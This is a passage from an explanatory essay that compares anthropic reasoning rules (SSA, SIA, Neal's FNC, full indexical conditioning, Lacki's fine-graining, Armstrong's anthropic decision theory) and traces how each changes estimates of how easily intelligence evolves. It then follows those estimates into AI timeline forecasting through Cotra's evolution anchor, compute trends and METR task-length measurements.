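If Npε is far below 1, this probability is approximately Npε. N and ε are the same whether evolution is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is p(easy)/p(hard), as under SIA.

Npε is tiny in any universe of ordinary size. Neal estimated that if each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores a single bit, the number of possible sets of memories is about 10 to the power of 30 billion. On very generous assumptions, he put the number of observers who could ever live in the observable universe at 10⁴². Even a universe with 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets is far too small to contain your double, so FNC favours easy evolution there by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Brewer and colleagues found that FNC also turns a log-uniform prior into 99.9% credence that p exceeds 0.001, and rejected the rule for that reason.

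### A companion in the Sun

Neal defends such conclusions by imagining companions who share our evidence but whose existence doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose about a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, and one in the Sun discovers humans. If intelligence evolves around one star in ten when evolution is easy and one in a million when it is hard, this discovery favours easy evolution by 100,000 to 1. The star-being would have existed either way, so its observation involves no selection effect.

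The star-being then tells us its conclusion. We have all the evidence it has, and Neal thinks we should agree with it. But if we use SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers, our existence favours neither hypothesis, and we and the star-being will disagree indefinitely.

SSA can restore the agreement if both sides put star-beings and planet-dwellers in the same reference class, but the shared answer then depends on how many star-beings there are. If planet-dwellers greatly outnumber them, everyone ends up at even odds. If star-beings are far more numerous, everyone ends up at 100,000 to 1 in favor of easy evolution. The number of star-beings seems irrelevant to a question about planets, though Neal grants that this dependence does not refute SSA outright.

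The argument has the same weak step as Adelstein's egg example. As far as we know, no star-beings exist, and someone who accepts SSA can say that a companion's opinion should persuade us only if the companion exists. Neal replies that an imaginary companion's reasoning is just as easy to work out as a real one's.

### What the empty sky does to a single step

Your memories include no contact with aliens, so FNC, like SIA, gives the most support to values of p at which intelligence is fairly common but nobody has reached us. Neal worked out how this limit on p affects the estimate for one evolutionary step.

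He treated p as the product of many uncertain factors. He gave one factor, such as the chance that single-celled life gives rise to many-celled life, an expected value of 11.1% and a probable range of 4% to 25%. FNC raised the expected value to 13.7% if no other species could have interfered with Earth, but to only 11.6% with a moderate potential for interference. With ten times that potential, it stayed at 11.1%. The lack of any sign of other civilizations limits the product of the factors, but the product can reach that limit without any one factor being large.

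This matters to AI forecasters, who care mainly about the steps that concern thinking. FNC might strongly favour a higher p overall yet hardly change the estimate for any one of those steps. But Neal's example starts from a narrow range of possibilities. FNC would still count overwhelmingly against a step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the product would be tiny whatever the other factors were.

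### When someone like you is certain to exist

FNC and SIA give different results when the universe is large enough to contain people with exactly your memories. The chance that such a person exists cannot exceed 1, so it levels off as the universe grows, just as the chance of heads, tails, tails did. The table gives the size of the universe as a multiple of 1/ε, the number of observers needed, on average, for one to have your memories. Here p is set to 1 if evolution is easy and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is hard.

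| Life-bearing planets | Chance that someone like you exists, if evolution is easy | The same chance, if evolution is hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ × 1/ε | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 |
| 10⁴⁰⁰ × 1/ε | nearly 1 | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 10⁶⁰⁰ to 1 |
| 10¹⁵⁰⁰ × 1/ε | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, and in any infinite universe, your existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

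Thinking this case unlikely is not enough reason to ignore it, because FNC, like SIA, favours larger universes, though only until they reach this size. Someone who starts with 99% credence in a universe with 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets and 1% in an infinite one ends up practically sure that the universe is infinite, and so loses the support for easy evolution.

Such a person also loses the evidence from echolocation and the background radiation, as they would with the narrowest reference class, because someone with their memories exists whatever the truth is about either. This is FNC's main weakness, and Neal calls infinite universes "a problem for FNC".

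As an interim solution, he advises ignoring the problem. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one can be crucial to questions about our own neighbourhood. But under his rule, it is crucial to the question of how easily intelligence evolves, because the odds in favour of easy evolution fall from 10¹⁰⁰⁰:1 to even as the universe grows. The answer someone gets by following his advice therefore depends on which universes they choose to consider.

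### Adding a sampling step

Neal briefly considered a version called "Full Indexical Conditioning" that would also take account of which observer you are. He set it aside because it seemed to require each observer to have a mystical "essence" besides their memories. Brewer and colleagues revived the idea without the essences, in a preprint they had not yet submitted to a journal.

In full indexical conditioning (FIC), you condition on two things together: someone with your memories exists, and that person is the one sampled. Brewer and colleagues compare this to running a simulation of a universe in which living beings may or may not arise. If none arise, the program reports that there were none. If some do, it picks one at random and prints that being's details, and those details are your data. The likelihood is

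(chance that someone with your memories exists) × (chance that this person is the one picked)

The first factor alone is FNC. To see what the second does, suppose that the universe contains M observers.

1. Each has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, so the chance that one of them does is about εM.
2. If one of them does, the chance that the program picks that one is 1/M.
3. The product is ε, however large M is, as long as there is at least one observer. If M is 0, the product is 0.
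4. Nobody knows M, so we average over its possible values, which gives ε times the chance that M is at least 1.

With N planets and a chance p of intelligence on each, the result is

ε(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

The factor ε is the same for every value of p, so it makes no difference. That leaves the weight SSA gave to our bare existence. A universe with a million times as many observers is a million times as likely to contain someone like you, but the program is a million times less likely to pick that person. Brewer and colleagues therefore conclude, as SSA's defenders do, that we can learn little about the abundance of life from our existence. In a universe with 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets, our existence favors neither easy nor hard evolution.

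FIC works better than FNC in a huge universe. If thousands of people share your memories, the chance that a randomly picked person has them is still ε, so the likelihood doesn't level off. The echolocation example still gives 100 to 1, provided one can define a random pick from an infinite population.

The main weakness is that the program needs a population to pick from, so it still requires a choice of reference class. Rewriting populations as proportions does not settle which class to use for evolution, as shown in the last section, and Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. They also point out that if the class includes only you, the sampling factor disappears and FIC becomes FNC. The choice of class can therefore change the answer from even odds to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

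FIC also inherits some of SSA's strange predictions. Neal imagines that an asteroid is about to kill everyone and that you are alone on an island on the far side of the Earth, so you will be the last human to die. Under SSA, you are less likely to be last the more people have ever lived, so you should start to suspect that historians and census-takers invented most of the past population. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference in a similar case. They compare the last survivor to a statistician whose method is sound but who happens to get misleading data. They add that the survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past, which would usually outweigh the effect. That is a fair reply about human history, but it is less reassuring about life elsewhere, where they say there is little outside evidence.

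### Lacki's fine-graining

In *The Noonday Argument*, Brian Lacki (2021) objects to any rule that lets people become certain about distant beings without observing them. He points out that SSA would make his own field, the search for signals from alien civilisations, almost pointless, because if aliens were numerous it would be surprising that we are not among them.

He thinks the same reasoning leads to solipsism. Suppose you start with a one-in-a-billion probability that you are the only conscious being. About 10¹¹ people have lived. Under SSA, the chance of being you in particular is 1 in 10¹¹ if they were all conscious, and 1 if only you are. This multiplies the odds of solipsism by 10¹¹, which raises your confidence that nobody else has ever been conscious to 99%.

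Lacki's alternative splits each theory into "microhypotheses", each of which specifies exactly which observer sees what. Observations eliminate some of these, and your credence in the theory is your total credence in those that remain. The alternative also keeps indexical facts separate. Learning which observer you are can change your view of where you are within a given universe, but it can't directly change your view of which universe exists.

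He illustrates the first part with an urn that contains either one ball or ten, numbered from 1. A hundred people at a conference each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody what they drew. You draw ball 1. The one-ball theory has a single microhypothesis, in which everyone draws ball 1, which your draw does not rule out. The ten-ball theory has 10¹⁰⁰ microhypotheses, one for each possible list of draws, and you draw ball 1 in a tenth of them. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 for the one-ball theory. This is the ordinary answer, and he reaches it without assuming that you are a typical participant.

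Suppose there are a hundred times as many fish as people, and we wonder whether fish are conscious. Under SSA, if the reference class is all conscious beings, finding that you are human counts against conscious fish by about 100 to 1. Lacki replies that all humans are conscious whether or not fish are, and that no physical mechanism would let conscious fish prevent conscious humans from existing, so being human is no evidence about whether fish are conscious. He likewise denies that finding ourselves human and on Earth is evidence that there are few aliens. He also rejects SIA's opposite inference, that our existence is evidence for a universe crowded with observers.

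Looking at other planets is different. Proxima b, the nearest potentially habitable planet outside the Solar System, orbits a red dwarf. Suppose one theory implies that every habitable planet around a red dwarf has life, and another implies that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ does. Finding life on Proxima b would nearly refute the second theory, because only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of its microhypotheses puts life around such a star.

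The approach's implications for our own evolution are less clear. The participants at the conference exist whichever theory is true, but we might not have existed if evolution were hard. If the evidence is only that a civilisation evolved somewhere, then in a vast universe nearly all the microhypotheses survive under both theories, and the odds stay even. If the microhypotheses specify whether someone with your exact memories exists, and the universe is too small for duplicates, such a person appears in a share of them 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger under easy evolution, so the answer is the same as FNC's. The first description fits Lacki's dislike of certainty without observation, while the second seems closer to the spirit of fine-graining. For this question, the main weakness of his approach is that its answer depends so much on how finely one describes the evidence.

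Lacki's rule also has an odd consequence, which he acknowledges. If researchers run the Sleeping Beauty experiment once, the rule gives Beauty a credence of one half that she wakes only once, and learning that it is Monday doesn't change that. If they run it many times, her credence that she wakes only once in the current run is one third. In an infinite universe, a chance experiment happens infinitely many times, so the right credence for Beauty could depend on whether there is a multiverse.

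### Choosing without credences

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks what an observer should do instead of what they should believe. One reason is that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's credences. A person who uses SSA and counts the choices of their copies along with their own will generally make the same bets as a person who uses SIA and ignores their copies.

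In his anthropic decision theory, you give each possible universe the probability that an outsider would give it, without taking your own existence into account. You treat your choice as linked to the choices of everyone who would reason the same way. Then you choose whatever gives the best expected result by your own values.

Armstrong's example is a version of Sleeping Beauty in which, each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she values her total earnings across all wakings, she should pay up to 67p per coupon, because she gets two winning coupons if the coin landed tails and one losing coupon if it landed heads. If she values her average earnings per waking, she should pay up to 50p.

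The same theory applies to a bet on evolution. Suppose an outsider thinks easy and hard evolution are equally likely. A thousand civilisations have evidence like ours if evolution is easy, but only one does if it is hard. In each civilisation one person can pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if intelligence evolves easily. They all reason alike, so either all of them buy or none do.

| What the buyers value | Result if evolution is easy | Result if it is hard | Expected result |
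|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains of all buyers | +£100 | −£0.90 | +£49.55 |
| Average gain per buyer | +£0.10 | −£0.90 | −£0.40 |

Someone who values the total should buy the ticket and would pay up to 99.9p, the same maximum as someone who accepted SIA and cared only about their own ticket. Someone who values the average should refuse to pay more than 50p, as would someone who accepted SSA. If the ratio were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of a thousand, the person who values totals would bet ten billion dollars against a cent, as Shulman and Bostrom described. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other bet with a small chance of an enormous gain, because that person cares about all the other winners.

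The dispute over reference classes reappears as a question of whom one cares about. Suppose the person who values averages also counts a million other people, whose number doesn't depend on how evolution works. The average then changes almost in proportion to the total, and the most they would pay rises from 50p to 99.9p.

The price a selfish buyer will pay depends on what they think a self is. Suppose that a thousand particular people would exist if evolution were easy, and only one of them, chosen by chance, if it were hard. A buyer who cares only about their own body loses nothing if someone else is the one who exists. If evolution is hard, they therefore have only a one in a thousand chance of bearing the loss, so they will pay up to 99.9p. A buyer who identifies with whoever is in their psychological position counts the loss in full and will pay up to 50p.

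Armstrong argues for these prices from the consistency principle that people should act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act beforehand. Beauty could make such a commitment on Sunday. Civilisations in different galaxies had no earlier chance to commit together, so Armstrong also needs the principle that it makes no difference how people came to face a choice. Civilisations are also not exact copies of one another. For agents who differ, he presents the theory as a practical proposal and not as the ideal way to decide, partly because they would also need to agree on how to divide their gains.

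Its main weakness for a forecaster is that it gives no credence in easy evolution that takes our existence into account. The only probability in the calculation is the outsider's, which is one half whether or not we consider that we exist.

The last table compares the four approaches, with hard evolution again meaning a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet.

| Rule | Easy against hard evolution, with 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets | Easy against hard evolution, in an infinite universe | Main weakness |
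|---|---|---|---|
| FNC (Neal) | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 | 1 to 1 | Cannot learn even from ordinary evidence in an infinite universe |
| FIC (Brewer and colleagues) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Still needs a reference class |
| Fine-graining (Lacki) | 1 to 1, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 if the evidence includes all your memories | 1 to 1 | Depends on how finely one describes the evidence |
| Anthropic decision theory (Armstrong) | No credence; bets at 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 for people who value totals, 1 to 1 for people who value the average per buyer | No credence; bets depend on how a person values infinite populations | Does not answer the question of what to believe |

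## Which assumption a forecaster should use, and how much depends on it

None of these rules is generally accepted, so a forecaster has to pick one or find a way to use several. A forecaster who adopts SIA can treat premise 2 of the evolutionary argument, that intelligence was not hard to evolve, as close to settled, while one who adopts SSA has to rely on the fossil record and the abilities of other animals to judge that premise.

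Under SSA, that evidence nearly cancels out. In the earlier examples, our late arrival counted against easy evolution by about 1.6 to 1, and the intelligence of octopuses and crows counted for it by 1.5 to 1. A forecaster who started with 20% credence in easy evolution would end with about 19%.

### Dividing credence between the rules

A forecaster who can't decide between the rules might average their results. Let s be their credence in SIA, and let e be the credence in easy evolution that SSA leaves them with. If SIA makes easy evolution practically certain, the total is

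s × 1 + (1 − s) × e

With half their credence on SIA, and SSA leaving easy evolution at 20%, this comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%.

| Credence in SIA | Total if SSA leaves easy evolution at 1% | Total if SSA leaves it at 20% | Total if SSA leaves it at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 28% | 55% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 95% |

The total is always at least s, however strongly the biological evidence suggests that intelligence rarely evolves. This makes averaging attractive to defenders of the evolutionary argument, who only need to persuade people that SIA is a serious possibility.

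But it isn't obvious that anyone should average in this way. One difficulty is that SIA weights hypotheses by numbers of observers and SSA weights them by shares, so the two sets of weights have no common scale. The 60% comes from converting each set into credences and then averaging. If the forecaster averaged the weights themselves, SIA's would swamp SSA's. In a universe with 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets, even someone who gave SIA one chance in 10⁹⁰⁰ would become almost certain that intelligence evolves easily. Neither rule settles whether to convert or average first, and most people would choose to convert first only because the alternative seems absurd.

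Another question is whether evidence about evolution should change the forecaster's credence in SIA. Suppose two forecasters both start with a credence of one half in SIA and 60% in easy evolution. Biologists then run a test that misleads them once in a million times, and it shows that evolving intelligence is hard. The first forecaster keeps their credence in SIA fixed and ends at 50% for easy evolution, because odds of a million to one barely change its probability under SIA. The second treats SIA as a hypothesis that can fail, as Adelstein and Carlsmith suggested for the Presumptuous Philosopher, and reasons that the result had a one-in-a-million chance if SIA was right and an 80% chance if SSA was. Their credence in SIA drops to about one in 800,000, and their credence in easy evolution drops to about the same level.

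The second procedure seems more sensible, because no biological discovery could change the floor that the first one sets. But the second treats a rule for forming beliefs as if it made predictions.

The table also depends on SIA giving near-certainty. SIA doesn't do so in an infinite universe, unless one compares densities of observers, and it may not if simulated observers count. A forecaster who accepts either complication can no longer rely on the floor that SIA provides. Someone who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory has no credences of this kind to average.

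### Wholly or moderately defused

Shulman and Bostrom reported the result under each rule instead of averaging. They concluded that the selection effect can be "wholly or moderately defused" as an objection to the evolutionary argument, wholly under SIA and moderately under SSA, where they found a mixed picture and "perhaps moderate support". They granted that under SSA the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but claimed that it rules out many of the specific ways this could be true, especially those that put the difficulty after the first nervous systems.

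*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) gives a less hopeful view. It treats people as if they had been picked at random, with chances weighted by consciousness. On this view our ancestors are not a random sample of life, so one or more steps in our own line might have had a chance per planet far below 1 in 10²⁴. The observable universe probably has no more than 10²⁴ planets. We can argue that steps are probable only if they happened off our line, like those that led to octopuses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the dates of evolutionary steps.

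These authors mostly agree about the evidence, since Shulman and Bostrom also relied on octopuses. They disagree about how much of the possible difficulty of evolving intelligence lies in steps that the octopus evidence can't show to be easy. Biologists disagree about that too. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) contrasts Simon Conway Morris, who argues that evolution converges so strongly that human-like intelligence was probable, with Nick Lane, who argues that large genomes, complex bodies and eventually minds like ours required the merger of two simple cells. Even if Lane is right, that merger needn't make AI hard to build, because programmers don't have to repeat it.

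"Moderately defused" seems fair if the forecaster cares mainly about the evolutionary steps that concern thinking, but "wholly defused" depends on a version of SIA that still works in an infinite universe.

### From evolution to engineers

Even if a forecaster were certain that intelligence evolves easily, this would support early AI only if premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty also held, and SIA doesn't establish that premise. Shulman's slides move from theories in which intelligence is easy to evolve to theories in which "AI is easy to design", but he noted that the speedup from intelligent search may vary from problem to problem.

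A little algebra shows how far the choice of rule can affect a forecast. Let m be the chance that engineers build human-level AI by some date if intelligence is easy to evolve, and h the chance if it is hard. With credence E in easy evolution, the forecast is

E × m + (1 − E) × h

so changing E moves the forecast by the change in E multiplied by m − h.

Suppose a forecaster puts m, the probability of AI if intelligence evolves easily, at 60%, and h, the probability if it doesn't, at 20%. Under SIA, easy evolution is nearly certain, so the forecast is 60%. If SSA leaves the probability of easy evolution at 20%, the forecast is 28%. Averaging the two probabilities of easy evolution gives 60%, and a forecast of 44%. SIA and SSA differ by 80 points on easy evolution but by 32 points on AI.

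The gap between m and h is largest for the people the argument was meant for, who expect engineers to solve a moderately hard problem but not an extremely hard one. It is close to zero for people who expect engineers to succeed at both, or to fail at both.

### The cost of re-running evolution

Engineers with enough computing power could repeat what evolution did instead of relying on ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much power that would take, starting from the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago.

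1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons.
2. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetical operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed take up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons together might take a few operations or fewer.
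4. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life.

They estimated that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, kept up for a year. The top of the range follows from the inputs (10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹). The bottom looks too low, because even one operation per second for each neuron gives 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had been growing ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would have added about fifteen orders of magnitude, which was not enough.

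Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence and often selected against it, since large brains use energy and delay maturity. Much of evolution consisted of arms races between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such inefficiencies would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but could not say whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. The argument from evolutionary algorithms might need savings of 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that it could succeed.

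Their figure also leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. They thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature. If it didn't, the computing needed could become infeasible. Using robots in the real world would not help, because they would live at the speed of real animals and might need millions of years to evolve intelligence.

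### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used a similar calculation and became one of the most influential forecasts of AI. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it.

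She estimated the first quantity by comparing it with biological processes, her "anchors". The evolution anchor is the computation done by every animal with neurons since neurons appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ operations per second for an average animal, about as complex as a nematode worm, gives 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range, converted from a rate to a year's total, is about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹, so the two estimates are compatible.

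According to the summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. She gave 65% to three anchors based on the computing speed of the human brain, 10% to one based on the size of the human genome, and 5% to one based on the computation a brain does between birth and the age of 32. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these anchors were far too low. Her combined forecast was about an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

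The evolution anchor was the highest of the anchors and was meant as a soft upper bound. If human search methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, engineers should not need more computation than evolution used. The Cold Takes post *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* defended the whole method along these lines while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms.

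Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms in a draft review. Simulating an environment could add a negligible amount of computation, or it could raise the total to 10⁶⁰ if the simulation included every molecule on Earth. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved only 3% of the weight because evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient. Ege Erdil estimated how much computation the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and got 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated this with the efficiency of a human brain and of a human body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure.

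Erdil also raised the selection effect, and estimated that it could add up to six orders of magnitude.

### How hard evolution multiplies the bound

The 10⁴¹ figure is the cost of one Earth history. If a planet like Earth has only a chance p of producing intelligence, someone re-running evolution should expect to need 1/p attempts, and the expected cost is

10⁴¹ / p

Erdil's six orders of magnitude therefore correspond to a chance of one in a million. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* makes its own estimate of the time needed to evolve human-like intelligence and acknowledges that the estimate leaves this factor out.

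For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, uses Epoch's data to estimate that training computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Extrapolating from PaLM at that rate gives a little under 10²⁷ operations for the largest training runs of late 2026. This is a projection, but an error of a factor of ten either way would barely change the table.

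| Chance p that one run succeeds | Expected operations | Multiple of a 10²⁷ training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁴⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10⁶¹ | 10³⁴ |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁴¹ | 10¹⁰¹⁴ |

Better algorithms have also been making each operation about three times as useful every year, so effective computation has grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that pace, it would grow from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020 to past 10⁴¹ in the late 2030s. A one-in-a-million chance of intelligence evolving would delay this by only six years, but a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would delay it by a thousand.

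The late 2030s date isn't a forecast, because that growth can't continue unchanged. Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, and that the price of computation would fall by at most six more orders of magnitude. But the comparison does show how much difficulty matters. If evolution succeeds once in a thousand tries, that is a nuisance for an engineer, but if it succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, the bound is worthless. SIA rules out this second possibility most decisively.

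Two things make p larger for engineers than for planets. Engineers who start with simulated neurons don't have to repeat any lucky steps that came before neurons, and they can save their progress. Suppose intelligence needs two steps after the first neurons, each with a one-in-a-million chance. In nature, both must happen on the same planet, which takes about 10¹² planets. Engineers who can recognise the first success can copy it and work on the second step from there, so they need only about two million runs.

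Success is hard to recognise because, in the dead end Shulman and Bostrom described, the wrong kind of nervous system might look as promising as the right one for a long time. They thought engineers could get stuck in the same way, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach that has stopped working.

None of this made much difference to Cotra's overall forecast. The evolution anchor had 10% of the weight, so even if it had required infinite computation, her probability for any date would have fallen by at most 10 points, and her 78% for 2100 would have stayed at 68% or more. The selection effect could have lowered her probabilities further only if it had led her to move weight from the other anchors to the possibility that all of them were too low.

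### What forecasters use now

Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 now looks late, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the error came mostly from an assumption unrelated to biology. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. According to the same retrospective, removing every anchor except the human brain barely changes the model's estimates. John Crox reviewed a later version of the model in 2025, and with his updated growth figures it predicted human-level AI in about 2030.

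Evolution has little part in the methods forecasters rely on today. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare surveys of experts, prediction markets, models based on trends in computing, and extrapolation from measured performance. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers checked it.) They recommend watching how long a task AI systems can complete unaided, how they score on private tests, and how much of AI research they do. None of these draws directly on evolution. It may still have an indirect influence, because some of the computing models were influenced by Cotra's report, which included the evolution anchor, and individual forecasters may have evolution in mind when they answer a survey.

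The likely reason, which Ahuja and Schmidt gave, is that an anchor taken from biology is useful as a first guess when there is little else to go on, and forecasters now have trends in AI performance to extrapolate.

These methods give different results. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing models, a median of 2047 from the latest large survey, and forecasts of one to four years from some leaders of AI companies. But neither SSA nor SIA can resolve a disagreement about whether progress will continue.

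### Evidence that our existence did not guarantee

People would have existed whether or not anyone managed to build capable AI. The performance of AI systems is therefore ordinary evidence, and a forecaster can learn from it under any rule that allows learning from the evolution of echolocation.

There is now a good deal of such evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its January 2026 table put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. The tasks are self-contained, many of them are in software, and a system that completes half of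 them is not yet a substitute for the person.

What this implies about evolution depends on how probable such progress would be if evolution were hard. Suppose a forecaster who uses SSA thinks it would be ten times as probable if workable algorithms for intelligence are plentiful as if they are rare. Then

posterior odds = 10 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.5 to 1

and their credence in easy evolution rises from 20% to 71%. No fossil has produced an update that large.

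A ratio of 10 is probably too high. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human-written text, so they start with the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. If evolution is hard, a blind search almost never finds such an intelligence, but imitating an existing one could still be easy. If this reduces the ratio to 2, the credence rises only to 33%.

The same fact makes evidence from present AI more useful to a forecaster than the argument from evolution. If engineers can learn from human minds instead of repeating the search that produced them, they may succeed even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This evidence mainly raises h, the chance of success if evolution was hard, which narrows the gap between m and h. Suppose that m is now 90% and h is 80%. The forecast is 90% under SIA and 82% under SSA with 20% credence in easy evolution. The choice of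 rule now changes the forecast by 8 points, compared with 32 in the earlier example.

Current AI systems also provide evidence about the last stretch of our evolution, from a crow's abilities to a human's, on which other animals provide little. Systems that write programs and prove theorems have covered some of that distance without evolving. But they learned from people, so they show that such abilities can be copied, which is weaker than showing that evolution would often produce them.

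Shulman warned that if the hard steps in evolution came early, with few or none near the end, AI might go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to the level of a person with little notice. AI has not followed that sequence. Current systems do some things better than nearly all people but fail at others that a mouse finds easy, so the forecaster has no clear moment of chimpanzee-level AI to wait for.

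The evolutionary argument still matters to someone who expects current methods to stall well short of human-level AI. They can't extrapolate from METR's measurements, and they expect progress from imitating human text to run out. If they ask whether some other method would work, they are in nearly the same position as Shulman and Bostrom's readers in 2012, with m well above h. SIA and SSA could still give them answers 32 points apart, and that difference applies to the share of their credence they give to current methods failing.
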